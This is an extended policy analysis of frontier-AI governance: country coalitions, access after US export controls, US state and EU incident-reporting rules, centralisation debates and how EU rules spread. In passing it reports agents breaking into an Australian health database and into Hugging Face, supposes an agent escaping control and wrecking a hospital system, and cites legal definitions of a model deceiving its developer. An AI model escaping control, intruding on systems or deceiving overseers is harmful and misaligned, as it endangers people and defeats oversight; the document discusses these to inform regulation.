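A country with no AI developers still decides what companies may sell there. Suppose an American developer earns 1 percent of its revenue in Norway, and meeting a Norwegian testing requirement would cost 2 percent of its revenue. The developer would do better to leave Norway. But if twenty countries that together bring in 25 percent of its revenue accept the same test, leaving them all would cost far more than complying. This is the best argument for a coalition, and it holds only if the members agree on one test.

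The threat of a ban also requires the coalition's members to stay united, which is difficult. Each member would prefer to allow the model while the others keep it out, because its companies would then get the new tool before their competitors. A ban does the most damage in the countries that depend most on the model, and the developer knows this. So the threat is most credible while customers can still switch to another product without much loss.

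Neither autumn coalition has threatened to keep out models that fail a test or never take one, and none of the signatories agreed to do so. The EU has binding rules in the AI Act, but they predate both coalitions' texts.

The Netherlands has a different source of leverage in ASML's chip-making machines. In theory, the Dutch government could make their export depend on safety testing. But the machines go largely to factories in East Asia, so restricting exports would first hurt chipmakers that do not train frontier models. It would also antagonize a military ally.

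### Sharing testers

Pooling testing staff is cheaper and draws fewer objections. If nine governments each hired three specialists, each team would be too small to do much, but the same 27 people in one place could evaluate a model properly. Britain signed in Paris, which helps because its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models and has working relationships with their developers.

Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway announced closer cooperation on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So far they have only stated their intent, but two countries can move faster than nine, and Norwegian engineers working at the British institute would learn things they could not learn from any public repository.

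Staff also do not secure access to models before release, which still requires the developer's consent. A developer that trusts the British institute may not want its test results passed on to eight other governments. The Paris signatories could have dealt with this by having the companies agree to joint testing in advance, but left existing arrangements unchanged.

### Bargaining for access

The case for bargaining together became much stronger on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a US export-control decision. A member of the Dutch government confirmed in writing that Dutch and European users had lost access because of a purely American decision, with no European say and no right of appeal (Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*). The same answer says that all users lost access. That includes users in Britain and Japan, founding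 members of the American supply-chain group Pax Silica, so being a trusted partner evidently did not guarantee access.

Four days later, two Dutch members of parliament submitted *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen* (2026), a motion stating that the availability of AI must not depend on the unilateral decisions of other countries. They asked the government to work with European partners on the computing power, research and talent needed to develop frontier models. The Dutch government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026), published in July, also includes strengthening European AI capacity.

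Building an alternative would improve Europe's bargaining position even if the alternative were somewhat worse, because a customer who can go elsewhere gets better terms. But building one takes years, and existing models will have improved by then. In the meantime, a coalition could ask for something smaller, such as 90 days' notice before a cut-off or an exemption for hospitals and power grids.

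The Paris signatories want AI to be "widely available to all", but no developer promised to keep its models available or to warn foreign customers before withdrawing them. The US government can overrule the companies, so a coalition that wants secure access also has to bargain with it. Bessent took part in the November discussions, but the United States did not sign.

### Getting the companies to sign

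The coalitions' most visible success has been persuading companies to sign commitments directly. In Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American labs, accepted commitments that the US government did not. Such promises may have some effect even without a treaty, because employees can cite them and a company that openly broke one might face consumer-protection claims for misleading its customers. Both effects are weaker when the promise is vague.

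Britain tried a gentler version of the same approach. King Charles invited AI leaders, including Demis Hassabis and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then worked out ten principles with the participants in confidential talks. It published them on 4 December, and the king held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the contributors.

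The Dumfries House Principles on AI hold that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. They also describe caution at the frontier as common sense and call for a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens (Constantin, *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) states that they are not meant "to prescribe a regulatory system".

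It is uncertain whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* relays a BBC report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed, and notes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The Ditchley Foundation describes participants from these companies, and from Amazon, only as contributors. The difference hardly matters for principles this general, since no tester could say whether a given model violates "prudence at the frontier".

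Google worked on the Dumfries House text but did not sign the Paris Declaration, which calls for disclosure, outside evaluation and a way to shut models down. This is consistent with companies signing more readily when the commitments are less demanding, but it is weak evidence because Google is only one company, has not explained its absence, and did sign in Seoul.

Unlike either coalition, the US government has deadlines for companies. LaCasse reports that the White House task force expects the companies in its September accord to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December. Internal controls and independent compliance committees are due a month later. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline. Even so, a company is likely to take a request more seriously from a government that has recently shut off its foreign sales.

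Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that it helps Britain as a host that it is neither the United States nor China. Both countries belong to the G20, so Burnham cannot proceed with only the willing countries, as Støre and Macron did. The agreement would cover the countries where most frontier models are developed, but Trump and Xi would have to accept the entire text.

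## What harm does it do to have many rule-makers?

Andy Burnham's proposed G20 agreement would add another text to a field that Brookings describes as "rapidly expanding". People who complain about the number of rule-makers usually treat several separate harms as one. Companies may have to repeat the same tests and paperwork, or obey laws that contradict each other. Companies and governments can pick the most lenient place or forum. An incident that crosses a border may not get a quick response, and small states can't staff every meeting. So far the paperwork seems to be a fairly small burden for companies that build frontier models. The gaps between the rules seem more serious than the overlaps.

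### Three state laws from one template

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier AI. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and to report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to weaken. Legislators agreed to rewrite most of it using the wording of California's law but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

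The three states use nearly identical definitions. In each, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York adds a supervisory office that the developers pay for. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds "the same core regulatory template" in all of them, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly right, because a company must keep track of three laws but can meet most of their requirements with the same work.

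OpenAI would like more states to copy the template until it becomes a national standard in practice. Lehane (2026) warns in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a patchwork of rules would divert resources from safety, "especially at start-ups and small companies". He gives no cost figures, and the three laws impose little on start-ups. Their fines for unreported incidents apply only to large developers, and a company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties under them. The warning is more convincing as a forecast of what could happen if more states each added their own demands.

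### One incident under three sets of rules

The European rules differ more. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers them one way to comply. Deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives it 72 hours. The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets four deadlines, depending on the harm. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the fines for breaking the AI Act.

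| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Companies that signed the Code and provide a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What counts | Theft of or tampering with weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage); a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | The same | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
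| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| By when | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest; then updates every four weeks and a final report |
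| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large developers only | None under the Code itself; under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A hypothetical San Francisco developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, sells in all these markets and has signed the Code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it learns that one of its agents has escaped its control, broken into a hospital in Rotterdam and permanently destroyed part of the system that runs the wards. A patient has died as a result. The American definitions don't require the victim to live in the state, so the company should plan to report everywhere.

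If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, the European deadline is Wednesday 3 March. New York's is Thursday morning, and California's is 16 March. If other patients are still in danger, the American laws also require a warning to a suitable authority by Tuesday morning. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that predates the governor's signature, would also require a report by Thursday to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

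Suppose the company resolves the incident on 30 April. By the end of June it will have made eight filings about one event: the urgent warning, one report for each of the three states, and four for the EU (an initial report, two updates and a final one). The four EU filings would be required even if the EU were the only rule-maker. The state reports are short, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description. California and New York also ask whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A company would have most of that material once it had written the EU report, which covers the victims, the chain of events and the company's response.

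The penalties differ far more than the forms do. The maximum fine for this company is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to find that the company broke the Act intentionally or negligently, but the lawyers would probably still give the European deadline most of their attention.

### Where following the strictest rule is enough

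A company can handle many of these differences by following the strictest rule. If it prepares its report by Wednesday, it also meets the later deadlines, and the American laws let it amend a report when it learns more. It can write one safety framework to New York's standard, which requires it to describe its methods "in detail", and publish the same document for California.

It can also treat every model above 10^25 operations as covered. But the lower threshold may cover too much. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. The American threshold can cover too little, because efficient developers can stay below it.

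The definitions of an incident are harder to reconcile because neither side's is stricter in every case. If thieves copied a model's weights but hurt nobody, the company would have five days to report the theft under the Code, but the American laws would probably not require a report. If a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring but caused no harm, the American laws could require a report, while the event might count as a near miss under the Code. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* also notes that the Code's reporting criteria are unclear.

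The company could report every such event to everyone. But SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law, and a report of an event that doesn't qualify may not get that protection, so a cautious lawyer might advise against volunteering it.

Following the strictest rule also doesn't reduce the number of authorities a company must report to. All three states do allow for a federal substitute, though. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A company that opts in then complies with the state's reporting rules by following the federal text, and violates state law if it doesn't. A federal document that is voluntary everywhere else could therefore become enforceable in California without an act of Congress.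 New York would still require copies of the reports, and the Illinois bill accepts only a federal rule that also requires independent audits. These clauses cover only federal rules, so a report to Brussels cannot replace one to California.

It is hard to find a case in these reporting rules where one law requires what another forbids. The most likely conflict involves secrecy. The Code lets a company remove details from an incident report to comply with other EU law, but not to comply with American law. If the US government classified the method the agent had used to break in, the company might have to withhold from the EU something it is supposed to report under the Code. California's SB 53 avoids the same problem because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

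### Tests, fees and what they cost

Duplicated testing is mostly a problem for the future. None of the three state laws prescribes a particular test, so each developer chooses its own tests and can publish one set of summaries of the results for all three states. The amount of testing would grow quickly if governments began to prescribe tests that differ in their details. If three jurisdictions each required their own version of an eighty-person uplift trial, the trials would need 240 novices.

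Registration is a clearer case of duplication today. New York requires large developers to file a statement about their ownership and contacts every two years, and Illinois requires one every year. Each state also divides the cost of running its scheme among those developers. With two states, this is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue. If thirty states did the same, developers would be funding thirty offices to process much the same documents.

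Brookings wants new tools to map the field. Such a map can show where rules overlap, but not how much the overlap costs. Three laws with the same wording are much cheaper to follow than three different ones, but a simple count would not show the difference. Figures for staff hours and legal fees per filing would be more useful, and OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing its own.

### When an incident crosses a border

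Reporting an incident to several authorities can speed up the response. In the Rotterdam example, the EU learns of the break-in directly from the company. If the company had to report only to California, the Dutch authorities would have to wait for California to pass the news on. SB 53 lets the state send reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments.

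Having no rule at all is worse than having many rule-makers. When one of OpenAI's agents got into an official Australian database of health statistics, Australia's problem was that too few rule-makers had authority over the company. The three American state laws would have been little help to Australia even if all had been in force. The agent injured nobody, as far as the public accounts show, so the breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under those laws unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI. In Europe, a serious breach of that kind would have had a five-day reporting deadline under the Code.

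Sending reports to many offices could still confuse the response. In the first days after the Rotterdam attack, the company would be answering questions from several offices, none with authority over the others, while its engineers tried to stop the agent. The reporting rules don't designate a lead office.

### The argument over centralisation

Academics were debating this question before any of these laws existed. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether a single international body should govern AI, and looked for answers in the history of trade and environmental agreements.

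Cihon and colleagues drew on the idea of a regime complex. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in a 2004 study of the rules for plant genetic resources, to describe a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. Cihon and colleagues define it somewhat more narrowly, as three or more international regimes on a common issue, with overlapping members and interactions that could cause problems. The UN bodies, WAICO, the OECD and the G7 fit this definition reasonably well. California and New York are not international regimes, so their experience is only limited evidence about bodies whose members are states.

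Two of their considerations, power and cost, favour a central body. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without such an authority, institutions can work against each other for decades. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, created a problem for climate policy by encouraging the use of chemicals called HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases. A central body is also cheaper to take part in, since members pay for one secretariat and travel to one set of meetings.

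However, central bodies are slow to create and hard to fix. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Lobbyists can also focus their efforts on a single body, although powerful companies can afford to send people to every forum when there are many. Strict rules tend to keep powerful countries out, so a body usually has to weaken its rules to get every country to join.

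Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They did not firmly favor either approach. In the meantime, they wanted somebody to monitor whether the existing bodies contradicted each other, coordinated their work and filled the gaps between them.

### Choosing a lenient forum, and staffing all of them

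Fragmentation lets governments and companies take an issue to whichever body they expect to give them the best result. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful examples of this. Rich countries, for instance, moved negotiations on intellectual property from one UN agency to another and then to the World Trade Organization, over the objections of developing countries. Something similar has happened with AI since 2025. The United States has put its effort into Pax Silica instead of the UN, and China has added WAICO alongside the UN bodies.

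Changing forums can also break a deadlock. Campaigners against landmines gave up on the existing talks and got a treaty by starting a new process. The September statement by Støre, Stubb and their colleagues may turn out to be a similar attempt, though so far it is only a request.

Moving to a territory with lenient rules only partly frees a company from stricter rules elsewhere. A developer cannot escape New York's law by moving its headquarters to Texas, because the law also covers models that operate in New York. It could escape the law by developing a model in Texas and using it only there, inside the company. The danger that companies will avoid rules by moving is therefore greatest for internal use, which is also the hardest for outsiders to observe.

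Small states find it harder to keep up with so many forums. If following one body properly takes half of a specialist's time, a ministry with two AI specialists can cover only four. The Global Dialogue, the ITU, the ISO and IEC committee, WAICO and the follow-up to the Paris Declaration already make five.

High attendance at the Global Dialogue can hide a shortage of technical staff, because sending a delegation takes far less work than sending an engineer to a committee that drafts tests. A central body would help states with this shortage only if it did the technical work itself and admitted them as members. The G7, for example, excludes most countries regardless of how many staff they have.

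### What several rule-makers are good for

Illinois is trying out an audit requirement that California did not adopt. Other states can copy it if the audits find serious failures. If the audits produce expensive reports that nobody uses, only Illinois has to repeal the rule. Developers must publish the audit reports, with redactions, so Californians can read them too. The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines are a similar trial.

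Comparing the state laws will be less informative than it looks, because the same few companies are subject to all of them. If every developer reports within 72 hours to satisfy New York, California won't find out whether its 15-day limit would have been enough. The states will still learn whether a rule is workable, and each will publish a yearly summary of incidents: California from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

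Having several enforcers also gives some protection if one of them fails to act. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Suppose each attorney general has a 30 percent chance of ignoring a violation, through lack of staff or political pressure. If their decisions were independent, all three would ignore it less than 3 percent of the time. In practice the risk is higher, because the same lobbyists can visit all three offices. The laws also have the same gaps where they use the same wording. None of their definitions covers a theft of weights that hurts nobody, so the third law adds no protection against it.

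The best-supported advantage of having many rule-makers is speed. Three states passed closely matching laws in just over nine months, while Congress passed none. If the federal government had been the only rule-maker, American developers would have had no legal duty of this kind to report incidents.

### How the 2020 argument looks now

Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to persist and the countries that lead in AI to resist global rules. Both expectations have held up. So has their view that a body open to everyone would have to give up enforcement power, and the Global Dialogue is an example.

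The other half of that trade-off, that a small group can agree on stricter rules, looks weaker. The Paris signatories were a small, like-minded group, but they agreed on no means of enforcement. The EU adopted binding rules with 27 members because it already had the power to make law and impose fines, which the Paris group lacked.

The worry that international governance is slow also needs qualifying. The UN had a first report from its scientific panel less than a year after creating it, much faster than the Kyoto Protocol. But the slow part of international governance has been getting states to accept obligations, which the UN has not yet started to do for frontier AI.

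The evidence on whether many bodies can organise themselves is mixed. The American states did coordinate, but they had a common template, and a governor and an industry wanted them to use it. Washington, Beijing and Brussels face no comparable pressure. Cihon and colleagues also warned that the underlying problem might be geopolitical, in which case a central body would only add complexity. Their warning has proved sound, because merging the UN's two AI bodies with WAICO would reduce travel but would not give anyone the right to inspect a lab in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

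## When do other countries adopt one jurisdiction's rules?

Governments can end up with the same rules without creating a central body, as California, New York and Illinois did by working from one template. This also happens across borders. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the European Union had gained great power over global business this way, without needing international institutions or other governments' cooperation. Frontier AI is a harder case because the EU has the strictest rules while most developers are American.

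### Five ways a rule can spread

A company that has changed its product to meet one market's strict rules may find it cheaper to sell the changed product everywhere. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, calls this the de facto Brussels effect. It can happen quickly because no foreign government has to act. But a customer in Peru who benefits from the change has no legal claim to it, and the company can drop it there if costs change.

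Legislatures can also copy the rule, which Bradford calls the de jure effect. Local companies that already follow the EU's rules sometimes lobby their own governments to adopt them. EU laws are fairly easy to copy because they are detailed and exist in many languages, which helps countries with few specialists of their own.

Trade law pushes governments toward international standards. Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly finished. They may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety. Peru won a case against the EU under this article in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, although an international food standard let other species share it.

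Wide use alone would not make an American test an international standard under WTO rules. In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that an international standardising body must be open to every WTO member, and that an organisation countries could join only by invitation did not qualify. Altman's forum would probably not qualify either if it admitted only democracies. ISO and IEC should qualify, so the United States could propose a test method through their AI committee, but other members could then change it. Even an ISO standard might have limited force. A government could argue that the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods and not online models, and the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 because it had too few members.

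A supplier can also make access to its technology conditional on following a rule, as Altman proposed for American models. This works only while the technology is scarce, because a government with several suppliers can refuse terms it dislikes. In May 2026 the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI about access to a model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, and LaCasse reports that OpenAI offered access and began contacting member states. A company that chooses which governments get a model could also set terms, but LaCasse adds that competitors were presenting themselves as alternatives.

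Finally, a state can rely on another state's tests. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has offered a faster procedure for products already approved in places such as the EU, the United States, Japan and Singapore. A country with no AI laboratory could treat models the same way, but only if the other state's test produces a result the country can cite.

### Bradford's five conditions

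According to Bradford, the company route requires five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also target something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical or unprofitable to make different versions for different markets, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

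| Condition | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Met | Met |
| Capacity to write and enforce rules | Growing at the centre, weak in many member states | Strong testers at CAISI, with no power to compel anyone |
| Will to make strict rules | Met for frontier models; weaker for other AI | Not met federally; three states have acted |
| Target that cannot move | European customers; not training or internal use elsewhere | American customers, and also most of the labs |
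| One version for all markets | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

Europe's enforcement capacity is new. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models, order corrections, impose fines and even require a provider to withdraw a model (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The national authorities are further behind. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance.

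Knowing what happens inside the labs is harder. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to a complaint by Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter whose signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used. In the same month, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

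The United States is unusual because it could regulate the labs directly as well as their sales. A federal law on how OpenAI trains and secures its models would apply in San Francisco even if OpenAI had no American customers. Moving a lab abroad would mean moving researchers and data centres, which is far harder than closing a sales office. The United States is therefore better placed than the EU on the fourth condition, and perhaps overall, but it lacks the third. Bradford said in 2021 that the country had been unwilling to regulate since the early 1990s, though she saw signs of a change.

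### Why training rules travel further

Developers first train a model on a huge body of data, which takes a lot of time and computing power. They then adjust its behaviour with further training, called fine-tuning, which usually takes less of both. Finally, they offer it through software whose filters, settings and notices can vary by customer.

A rule about the first stage of development tends to reach every market. Suppose EU law required developers to exclude papers on making pathogens more dangerous from the training data. The finished model would lack that knowledge in Brazil too, unless the developer trained a second model for other markets. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call such a split "early forking". The company changes a fundamental feature early in development and may then have to maintain two sets of technology in parallel.

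By contrast, the AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and a developer can do this with a notice that only European users see. Rules about what a model refuses to do fall in between, because fine-tuning two versions of a model costs much less than training two models. Rules on protecting a model's weights resemble training rules, because thieves who copy a model from a server in Texas can use it anywhere.

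### The company's choice

A company facing a new rule in one market has to compare four amounts:

- *R*, the yearly revenue at stake in that market, after ordinary running costs
- *C*, the cost of complying in that market
- *E*, the extra cost of complying everywhere else too, including lost sales
- *V*, the cost of making and maintaining a separate version

The company earns *R − C − E* from the regulated market if it complies everywhere, *R − C − V* if it makes a separate version, and nothing if it leaves. It will therefore apply the rule everywhere when *E* is smaller than *V* and *C + E* is smaller than *R*.

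The numbers in this table are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. The training rule is the one about pathogen papers. The deployment rule bars a chatbot from giving a medical diagnosis without a doctor's supervision.

| | Training rule, large market | Deployment rule, large market | Training rule, small market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at stake (*R*) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 60 |
| In-market compliance (*C*) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
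| Extra cost of complying everywhere (*E*) | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| Separate version (*V*) | 800 | 10 | 800 |
| Result if it complies everywhere | **1,920** | 1,650 | −20 |
| Result with a separate version | 1,150 | **1,940** | −790 |
| Result if it leaves | 0 | 0 | **0** |

A training rule does not always spread, even from a large market. If leaving out the data made the model much worse, *E* might be 3,000 instead of 30, and the company would rather train a separate European model for 800. If it also earned only 500 in Europe, it would do better to leave.

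The company can also delay release only in the regulated market. Suppose a required test takes 71 days and a new model raises revenue by 10 percent. If the company earns $2 billion a year in the regulated market and $20 billion a year worldwide, waiting costs about $39 million in that market alone, or about $389 million everywhere. The company would probably release the model in the United States first and in Europe after the test. A duty to test before release may therefore delay the model in only one market, although the company would face pressure to fix the model everywhere if the test revealed a serious problem.

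### Who signed the European Code

The EU's Code of Practice is the best available test of the company route, since it covers the same models that companies sell elsewhere. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies an easier way to show that they comply with the AI Act's mandatory duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses that advantage for the topics the chapter covers.

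Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and so must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

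Meta refused to sign the EU AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Google signed despite similar worries. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe, but also estimated that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to the European economy by 2034. Expected growth on that scale gives a company a strong reason to stay in the European market.

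The signatures are weaker evidence of a Brussels effect than they may seem. At the Seoul summit in 2024, a year before the Code existed, sixteen companies had already promised to set risk thresholds for their models. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work lined up with the Code as enforcement approached. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI changed its practices to fit the Code or the Code largely describes what OpenAI was already doing. Stronger evidence would be a burdensome practice that a lab adopted worldwide because of the Code and that no American law required.

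Smaller developers have hardly responded to the AI Act in public. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million description pages for models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face. Only 1,394, or 0.033 percent, contained a relevant mention of the AI Act, and most of these were short statements about compliance and who was responsible for it. One developer mistook a computing threshold in the Commission's non-binding guidelines for part of the Act.

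These figures do not show that developers ignore the law, because they may deal with compliance elsewhere. The Act also requires less from developers of free and open-source models. Unless their models pose systemic risk, they need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found one case that looks like a small Brussels effect. The owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 officially retired both models, partly to prepare for the AI Act. They withdrew support for all users, not only Europeans.

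### Models held back from Europe

Companies have sometimes responded to a jurisdiction's rules by leaving its market or delaying releases there. DW's *Europe's AI bosses sound warning on soaring compliance costs* (2024) reported that Apple and Meta had withheld some of their most advanced AI from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is much broader, covering 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

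About 11 percent of the releases came later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all, as did 7 percent in Britain. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, but it had to infer the reasons from public sources and calls the attribution tentative. The main barrier was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

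Some companies responded to data protection rules by holding models back from the EU market, although under the theory a rule about training data should spread. This fits the formula if giving up the data would have made the model worse everywhere. Meta held back the largest share of its releases in the EU, about 26 percent. It gave away the weights of many of its models during this period, so it may have had less European revenue at stake than a company selling subscriptions.

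Enforcement also matters. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but GovAI thinks the EU had more delays in language model rollouts because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to the models. John Lidiard, who co-wrote GovAI's study, wants policymakers to weigh such delays when they design rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

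The delays have become rarer. The EU waited for the highest-ranked model at the time only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though developers could use the model through its API from the start. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to the EU or Britain. GovAI now considers American national security concerns a potentially greater barrier to European access than regulation, citing the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos.

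### What Europe postponed

The EU has postponed a large part of its own AI law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, delays the duties for high-risk systems, including software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

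One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were supposed to have standards and guidelines before they had to comply. A legislature can impose a duty long before anyone has agreed on how to meet it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only gained time, because the law remains too demanding.

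The EU kept its timetable for the frontier model rules. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office would enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers from that date, including measures against loss of human control. Postponing the high-risk rules still makes the Act less attractive to copy, because foreign legislators won't have much evidence of whether those rules work until at least 2028.

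### Laws outside Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026, is the clearest case of partial copying. Yoo (2026), in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, describes a rushed process "inspired partly by the EU AI Act" and notes that the government had not released key decrees and guidelines in advance. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, compares the law with the EU's and Colorado's. Like the EU's, the Korean law combines transparency duties with safety requirements for frontier models.

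According to Cooley, however, the Korean law's safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the three US state laws and ten times the EU's. The law also covers foreign systems that affect users or markets in Korea. The US International Trade Administration reports that the Korean ministry in charge stresses "minimum regulation" and will mostly refrain from investigations and fines for at least the first year. Foreign developers may therefore have little to fear from the Korean rule, even though it reads much like the EU's.

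Brazil's bill is closer to the European model but is not yet law. Covington (2024) called it "modeled on the EU AI Act", while the OECD notes that it draws on several international models and that it stresses Brazil's technological sovereignty. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies planned a vote for 27 May 2026 but did not hold it, and had not set a new date by August, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

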